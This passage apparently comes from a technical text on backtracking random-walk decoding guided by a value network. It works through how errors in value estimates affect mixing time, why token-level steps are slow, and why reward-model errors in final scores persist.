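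Errors at earlier prefixes still affect how long the walk takes. If every estimate is within a factor c of the true value and a response has H steps, the number of moves needed to come close to the long-run probabilities grows at most in proportion to H²c⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. Compared with exact estimates, estimates that are wrong by a factor of 2 raise this bound by a factor of 16. In ordinary guidance, such errors can multiply at every step.

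The assumption is strong because it must hold for every prefix. A value network violates it by giving almost zero to a prefix from which success is likely, and the walk may then take very long to find those successes. Even with exact values, the walk is slow because it backtracks half the time, and only about one visit in 2H is to a finished response. For a 1,000-token response, H² is a million moves, while ordinary decoding takes 1,000 steps. Using blocks as the steps is more practical, since a response of ten blocks has an H² of 100.

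Backtracking also can't correct errors in the final score. If a reward model overrates a kind of finished response, the walk will produce that kind of response as often as the faulty score implies.
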